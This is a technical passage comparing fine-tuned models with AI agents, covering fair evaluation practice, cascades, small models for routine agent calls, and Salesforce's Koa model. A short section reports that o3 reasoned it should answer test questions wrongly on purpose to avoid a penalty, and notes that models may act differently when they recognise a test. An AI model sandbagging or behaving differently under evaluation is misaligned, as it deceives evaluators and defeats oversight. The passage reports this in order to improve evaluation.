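A fine-tuned model may have learned from thousands of labelled cases, while the agent it is compared with gets a one-line instruction. Such a test shows how much the labels help, but not which system uses them better. A fairer test lets the agent's developer use the same labels to write instructions and choose examples, as Šuppa and Kopčan did with Jev. Both systems should also get only the information they will have in real use. BIRD, for instance, supplies an expert's hint with every question, but real users don't write such hints.

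A setting applied equally to both systems can still favour one of them. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE, a version of it fine-tuned for programming, at a temperature of zero and at each model's recommended temperature. They ran both models in the harness where DeepSWE had trained.

| Model | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, fine-tuned | 34.4% | 19.2% |
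| Qwen3-32B, general | 23.9% | 22.3% |

Fine-tuning appears to add about 10 points at the recommended temperatures but to lower scores at temperature zero. Scores were also no steadier at zero. Each system should therefore run at the settings its owner would use.

Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to disclose the harness and either hold it fixed or vary it systematically. A single fixed harness suits a comparison of general models, but it can disadvantage a model fine-tuned in a different one. DeepSWE scored 3 points lower in a harness that was new to it, and other fine-tuned models have lost far more.

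Limits on steps and time usually put the agent at a disadvantage, because a classifier needs only one call. GPT-5.6's weak WebShop result, for example, came from a test with a limit of 15 steps. An unequal limit doesn't always affect the result, and researchers can check by rerunning the test with a longer one. Liu and Han gave OpenCode 96 minutes per task with one model and gave Claude Code ten hours. When they reran OpenCode with the longer limit, it passed 32 of 89 trials instead of 31, so the time limit didn't explain its lower score.

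A system allowed more attempts than another has an advantage. DeepSWE solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5). Achieving the higher figure in real use requires a reliable way to identify a correct attempt, and the figure should be reported with the cost of all five attempts.

A comparison that leaves out cost favours the agent, which can spend more on steps, reasoning and retries. The extra spending may bring no improvement, as with GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code.

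### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would bring a penalty. Doing so would make its score too low. A model that takes more care in tests than in ordinary work would score too high. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, mentioned earlier, suggests that the problem may be growing.

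A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and no formula can correct for this because the size and direction of the effect are unknown. Evaluators can make test cases look like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning for mentions of a test, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a sample of real use. None of these methods is certain to work, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

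### The fine-tuned model's familiar test set

Researchers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of one collection of cases. They then train and test the fine-tuned model on cases from the same sources and period, labelled by the same annotators. Its score measures how well it handles similar cases, but it may do worse on unfamiliar ones, as the anxiety classifier and Visa's model did.

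Overlap can also come from an earlier stage of training. Memon and colleagues kept eight BIRD databases out of their own training data, but the model they started from, OmniSQL-7B, had already been trained on all of them. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model should check what its makers trained it on.

A test set can be fair even if it comes from the same source as a model's training data. If future cases will also come from that source, the model's advantage is real. Testing on cases that arrived after the training data ended shows how much of the advantage remains.

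### A protocol for a team's own comparison

A team choosing between an agent and a fine-tuned model could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect fresh cases.** Take a random sample of several hundred from the team's own work, all newer than either model's training data. Two people label each case separately and settle their differences. Remove cases that the available information can't decide.
2. **Lock most of them away.** Let the developers of both systems use the same remaining cases, labels and written rules. Before opening the locked set, write down how to measure success and how large a gap would change the decision.
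3. **Match real conditions.** Give each system the harness, settings, tools and time limits that it would have in use. Record every run that ends at a limit.
4. **Run each system several times.** Three to five runs will show how much the results vary. If the gap that matters is about 5 points, plan on at least 450 cases.
5. **Grade without names.** Hide which system produced each output. If a language model does the grading, have people grade a sample and report its error rate separately for each system.
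6. **Report cost with accuracy.** Include model charges, training, staff time and the work of correcting mistakes.
7. **Read the trajectories.** Look at successes as well as failures for copied answers, broken tools and violated rules.

The last step takes the most judgement, and a language model can help with long trajectories. The model's findings then need checking too, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task. They recommend comparing the model's findings with people's. Reading trajectories can also reveal differences between systems with equal scores. In the airline test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo solved similar shares of tasks on all five attempts, but persistent customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini.

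Suppose a team runs this comparison on 400 cases. Only the agent is right on 36 of them and only the fine-tuned model is right on 24, so the agent leads by 3 points. The standard error is √60 / 400, or 1.9 points, which puts the true gap between about −1 and 7 points. If the team had decided that the agent must lead by 10 points to justify its higher running cost, it can choose the fine-tuned model now. If a lead of 2 points would be enough, it needs more cases.

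## Can trained models and agents be used together?

A fine-tuned model can answer the easy cases and leave the rest to an agent (a cascade), take over repetitive calls inside the agent, or serve as the agent's model. In 2026 tests on database questions, a cascade cost 20% to 33% less than an agent alone, mostly at similar accuracy. Moving some calls to smaller models saved 28% in one working system. A model that Salesforce trained for its own business software beat the untrained version but not the best general models.

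### A fast model in front of an agent

In a cascade, a cheap model answers when it is confident and passes other cases to a costlier one. Memon and colleagues built a cascade for questions that call for a database query. Its cheap part, LuthorSQL, is a 7-billion-parameter model with two small sets of weights added by LoRA, one for proposing queries and one for judging them. It handles a question as follows:

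1. The model reads the question and the database's schema once. It then fills in a kind of form, with entries for the columns to return, the filters to apply and the order of the results. It scores all the options together instead of writing the query word by word.
2. Ordinary code turns the most probable versions of the form into as many as 32 SQL queries and runs them.
3. The judging part, called the validator, scores each query. The system groups queries that return the same result.
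4. The system subtracts the second-best group's score from the best group's. If this margin is at least 3.0, it returns the best answer. Otherwise it passes the question to an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, along with up to eight candidate results. The agent can pick one or write its own query.

LuthorSQL typically takes 0.84 seconds per question on one GPU. Its form can't express about 15% of the questions in BIRD's development set, which is one reason to back it up with an agent. Memon and colleagues chose the margin of 3.0 using 796 questions, then tested it on different ones. The savings in the table exclude LuthorSQL's computing costs, on the assumption that the organisation already owns the hardware.

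| Test questions | LuthorSQL alone | Opus alone | Cascade | Passed to Opus | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 348 from BIRD, average of three runs | 63.2% | 79.5% | 80.5% | 50.9% | 30.1% |
| 693 from KaggleDBQA and Spider-Realistic | 70.3% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 51.9% | 19.9% |
| 227 new questions, in Claude Code | 63.9% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 55.1% | 20.1% |
| 227 new questions, through the API | 63.9% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 55.1% | 33.3% |

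The cascade is nearly as accurate as Opus, even though LuthorSQL alone is far less accurate, because LuthorSQL is usually right when its margin is high. The cascade left 102 of the new questions to LuthorSQL, which answered 98 of them correctly.

### Why answering half the questions saves only a third of the cost

Let *q* be the share of questions passed to the agent, *c*_p the average cost of a passed question, and *c*_a the average cost when the agent answers everything. If the small model's computing is free, then

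$$\text{saving} = 1 - q\,\frac{c_p}{c_a}$$

The cascade passed 50.9% of the 348 BIRD questions to Opus and saved about 35% of the cost of using Opus alone. It would have saved 49.1% if every question cost the same, but the questions that LuthorSQL finds hard also take Opus more work. When Memon and colleagues called Opus directly through Anthropic's API, a passed question cost 1.22 cents, while their figures imply an average of about 0.96 cents across all the questions. The cascade therefore cost 0.509 × 1.22 / 0.96, or about 65%, of what Opus alone cost. On the 227 new questions, the same formula puts the cost of a passed question about 21% above the average.

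Part of the difference is a fixed cost. The provider charges once to store each database's schema for reuse, and the cascade spreads that charge over fewer questions.

Passing LuthorSQL's candidates to Opus along with the question raised the cost of a passed question to 2.23 cents through the API, because the candidates added about 1,250 input tokens at full price and made Opus write a third more. The cascade then cost 18% more than Opus alone. Claude Code's fixed cost per session had hidden this in the earlier runs. The candidates didn't make Opus more accurate either, unlike the trained model's suggestions to GPT-4 in the 2023 shopping test. Memon and colleagues therefore passed on only the question in their later API tests, including the one in the table.

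### Two results on the same new questions

The two runs on the 227 new questions differ in more than price. In the earlier run, each Claude Code session handled up to 25 questions, and the agent saw LuthorSQL's candidates. Opus alone got 221 questions right, seven more than the cascade's 214. Four of those seven were among the 102 questions that LuthorSQL kept, all of which Opus alone got right. The other three came from the 125 questions that LuthorSQL passed to Opus, which got 116 right with the candidates and 119 without them.

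In the API run, each question had its own conversation and Opus saw no candidates. Opus alone got 217 of the 227 questions right, and the cascade got 216. The gap narrowed because Opus alone did slightly worse and the cascade slightly better, but a rerun could change either score by a few questions. The API run is the better guide to a cascade that passes on only the question. Neither gap is statistically significant, though, and the test is too small to rule out a loss of several points.

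Other tests did find a loss. With the same design on the 348 BIRD questions, the cascade scored 2.0 points lower than Opus alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If the agent does equally well on passed questions in both arrangements, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = (1-q)(a_a - a_s)$$

where *a*_a and *a*_s are the accuracies of the agent and the small model on the questions that the small model keeps.

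A margin that works on one set of questions can fail on another. On BIRD's development questions, the cascade scored 81.6%, compared with 84.5% when Opus answered every question with the candidates. At a given margin, LuthorSQL was about as accurate as it had been on the 796 tuning questions, but Opus was much more accurate. For margins between about 2.5 and 4, Opus's lead grew from 1–3 points on the tuning questions to 12–15 points on the development questions. Opus may have remembered some of the development questions from training. A developer should test both models on the questions that the small model would keep, preferably new ones.

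A cascade can improve accuracy when the agent is weaker. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in place of Opus, the cascade scored 1.0 point higher than DeepSeek alone, because LuthorSQL was more accurate than DeepSeek on the questions where LuthorSQL's confidence was high.

### How a bad confidence score defeats a cascade

A cascade needs the small model to be less confident when it is wrong, a property called discrimination. LuthorSQL's margin ranks questions well, although it isn't a probability. In a simulation on the 693 questions, a cascade that used the margin to choose which questions to pass on scored 85.6%, compared with 78.9% when the same number were chosen at random.

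*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested cascades on a task from Khan Academy, an online education organisation. Models judged whether a student's conversation about a maths problem met a marking criterion, and three experts had judged each of the 2,100 cases. Each small model output a confidence score from 0 to 100. These were general models without fine-tuning, but a trained model's confidence can fail in the same ways. The accuracy columns show Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

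| Small and large model | Discrimination | Passed on | Small alone | Cascade | Large alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.68 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, all near the top of the scale. Even at a threshold of 99, many of its mistakes never reached the large model, and its cascade was the only one significantly less accurate than the large model alone. GPT-5.4-nano was right more often than its confidence suggested, so it sent nearly half the cases to the large model. This preserved accuracy but lost much of the saving.

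In a more extreme example, *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model, trained by a form of distillation, whose reported confidence was at the maximum even though it failed nearly half the time. No confidence threshold would help in a cascade, because the system would either accept all the model's answers or pass everything on. If it passed everything on, the small model would only add cost.

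If a model is poorly calibrated on new work, its old confidence threshold can let through too many mistakes. For example, answers given with 90% confidence might be right only 70% of the time. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) proposes choosing an acceptable error rate instead. The method uses labelled cases to work out which answers can't be ruled out for a new case, and the small model answers only if exactly one remains. The guarantee on the error rate still depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones.

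A cascade may not be more accurate than its larger model, even when the smaller model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cascade that put Jev, the commercial classifier described earlier, in front of a language model that judged pairs of answers. Jev's confidence usually separated its correct answers from its mistakes fairly well, but the two models tended to be wrong about the same pairs. Jev's confident answers therefore corrected very few of the language model's mistakes, and the main benefit was lower cost.

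A cascade therefore makes sense at high volume, when the small model is nearly as good as the agent on the questions it answers itself. At 10,000 questions a day and the API prices above, a 35% saving is worth about $34 a day, or $12,400 a year. Renting a GPU all year at $2.50 an hour would cost $21,900, so the saving depends on owning the hardware or sharing it with other work. A loss of 2.0 percentage points in accuracy also means 200 more wrong answers a day, so the cascade isn't worthwhile if each one costs more than about 17 cents. An organisation may still want a cascade to keep more questions on its own machines, though about half would still go to Opus.

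### Small models for repeated calls inside an agent

A cascade divides the incoming cases, but a developer can also divide the agent's own work, with a large model planning and small ones handling routine calls. In the Nvidia position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that this will become the normal design. They count a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on a common consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

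They argue that an agent uses little of what a general model can do. A typical call to the model has long, fixed instructions and must return one kind of output, such as a tool call in a set format. A small model trained on that format doesn't need to handle others and is less likely to use the wrong one. Small models can also do this work well. For example, Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools.

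The economic argument is that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours, so a team can correct its behaviour overnight. The agent also produces the training data as it works, because every call records an input and an output. Belcak and colleagues propose this procedure for converting an existing agent:

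1. Log the agent's calls, except those that talk directly to a person, with their inputs, outputs and tool use.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal or confidential information.
3. Group similar calls automatically to find recurring jobs, such as recognising a request or summarising one type of document.
4. Choose one or more small models for each job, considering their abilities, licences and memory needs.
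5. Fine-tune them on the examples, for instance with LoRA or by distilling the large model's answers.
6. Retrain them from time to time on new logs, along with any model that decides where each call goes.

The team should also keep only logs from runs where the whole task succeeded, or the small model will learn from the large one's mistakes. The researchers estimate that small models could handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, an agent system that imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs. They based these estimates on what each agent does and didn't test them by replacing any calls.

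### Do the objections to small models hold up?

Belcak and colleagues discuss the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that a small model can be fine-tuned and can do more reasoning, and that agents break hard problems into simple parts.

Later evidence supports them on some tasks. The half-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-5.4 at extracting relations is one example. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on whole procedures for booking travel, supporting Zoom customers and processing insurance claims. It reached 87% to 98% of the quality of a leading model that had the procedure in its context. Retraining it after a change took 30 to 50 minutes, though Lease End's experience suggests that collecting and checking new examples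 can take much longer. Amazon's *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a 350-million-parameter model passed 77.6% of a tool-use test, compared with 30.2% for the best competitor. The competitors were old models, so the result doesn't show how it would do against current ones.

By contrast, the fine-tuned model for Trainium kernels solved far fewer tasks than Opus. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that small general models did badly as direct replacements. On seven business tasks, Gemma-4-26B succeeded 31.4% of the time in a standard harness, compared with 89.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

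They then had Gemini read the failures and revise the harness. For budget approvals, the new harness gave Gemma a step-by-step plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message twice. Success rose from 75.0% to 98.3%. Across the seven tasks, Gemma reached 80.2% success at 4% of Gemini's cost, without training. This result supports the claim that small models can do much of an agent's work, but it weakens the case for fine-tuning them. But when the researchers added more varied workflows to two of the tasks, average success fell from 89.1% to 68.0%, and the weakest small model averaged only 25.0% even in its revised harness.

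Another objection is that large hosted models may be cheaper because a provider can keep its machines busy with many customers' requests. A company that runs its own small model may leave a GPU idle and must pay people to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues call this view valid and leave the question open, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. Hosted models have since become much cheaper, as in the radiology example, and this strengthens the objection for a company with few requests.

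They also accept that large models might prevail simply because the industry has already invested in them. The evidence is mixed. Some companies have begun to train their own models, while OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning.

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) applies the conversion idea to a home-automation agent already in use. It tests small models separately at each point where the agent calls a model, and reports a 28% cut in spending on hosted models with no loss in task success. That is far less than a 10- to 30-fold reduction because the lower price applies only to the calls that can be moved to small models. If moving those calls made them almost free, they must have accounted for little more than 28% of the original spending.

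Larger models weren't always better, and the best model differed from one call to another. At the calls that operate devices, the problem was calibration rather than accuracy. Some models were too confident and others weren't confident enough. Choosing a model for each point in the program needs no confidence score, because the choice depends only on which call is being made. But this method can't send an unusually hard request to a stronger model, as a cascade can.

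Other systems choose among general models during a task. *AgentRouter* (2026) reports 72% lower cost with less than 3% loss of quality on 2,400 agent runs. In *Planner-as-Router* (2026), the planner assigns a model to each part of the task, which cut costs by 44% but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Neither result depends on a model fine-tuned for the task, so a developer should first try a cheap general model at each call. Fine-tuning is worth adding if the cheap model fails at a call that the agent makes very often, in a stable format, with an output that software can check.

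### Training the agent's own model

A company can also train the model that runs the whole agent. In *Salesforce Koa*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a model for agents in Salesforce's customer-management software. They started from Nemotron-3-Super-120B, an open Nvidia model already trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it further with a variant of GRPO.

Salesforce's customers describe an agent's tools, rules and workflow in a language called Agent Script. The researchers turned such descriptions into simulated conversations, so they needed no records of real customers. A smaller model, which stayed frozen, played the customer, produced the tools' results and judged the outcome. For most conversations, the reward was

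$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row} \\ \dfrac{\text{parts of the request resolved}}{\text{all parts of the request}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When part of the request needed customer data, the judge could count that part as resolved only if a successful tool call supported the answer, so a plausible but invented answer received no credit.

Chen and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning. The table compares both methods on BFCL's multi-turn conversations, τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, and CRM Bench, an internal test whose tasks mostly need a single response.

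| Version | BFCL, several turns | τ²-bench | CRM Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron before further training | 54.1% | 68.6% | 0.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.3% | 70.0% | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning, public and synthetic data | 59.5% | 69.4% | 0.86 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on Salesforce tasks | 57.5% | 69.7% | 0.86 |
| Koa as deployed, with weights stored in 8 bits | 53.5% | 69.3% | 0.87 |

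Chen and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because of its 5-point gain on BFCL. Such training may suit long conversations because the model practises continuing from its own earlier choices, including bad ones. But the comparison with supervised fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two methods used different synthetic data and the supervised run changed the weights very cautiously to avoid damaging the model's existing skills. Supervised fine-tuning also did slightly better on τ²-bench, which also uses multi-turn conversations. The deployed version lost the whole BFCL gain, mostly when the researchers compressed its weights.

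Koa's advantage is clearer on work like Salesforce's own. On 97 simulated business tasks, it succeeded on 87%, compared with 79% for the original Nemotron, 82% for GPT-4.1 and 91% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The test set is small, so Koa succeeded on only about seven more tasks than Nemotron, and GPT-5.5 on about four more than Koa.

The training on Salesforce tasks had a small effect of its own. On tool calls labelled by people, it raised the share that were fully correct from 82.5% to 84.2%, and the deployed version reached 84.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 78.8%. It chose the right tool slightly more often than Koa, but its mistakes were mainly in the tools' inputs, where Salesforce's conventions may matter. On a synthetic set judged by language models, the Salesforce training made no difference, and GPT-5.5 scored 90.2% and Koa 84.7%.

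Koa needed 40 high-end GPUs for training, and its 120 billion parameters make it much more expensive to run than the small models Belcak and colleagues have in mind. Salesforce can spread that expense over many customers, and it gains control over when the model changes. A company with one modest workflow would face the same kinds of expense but have far fewer runs over which to recover them. It could also have scored higher on the 97 tasks by using a general model, without training anything.
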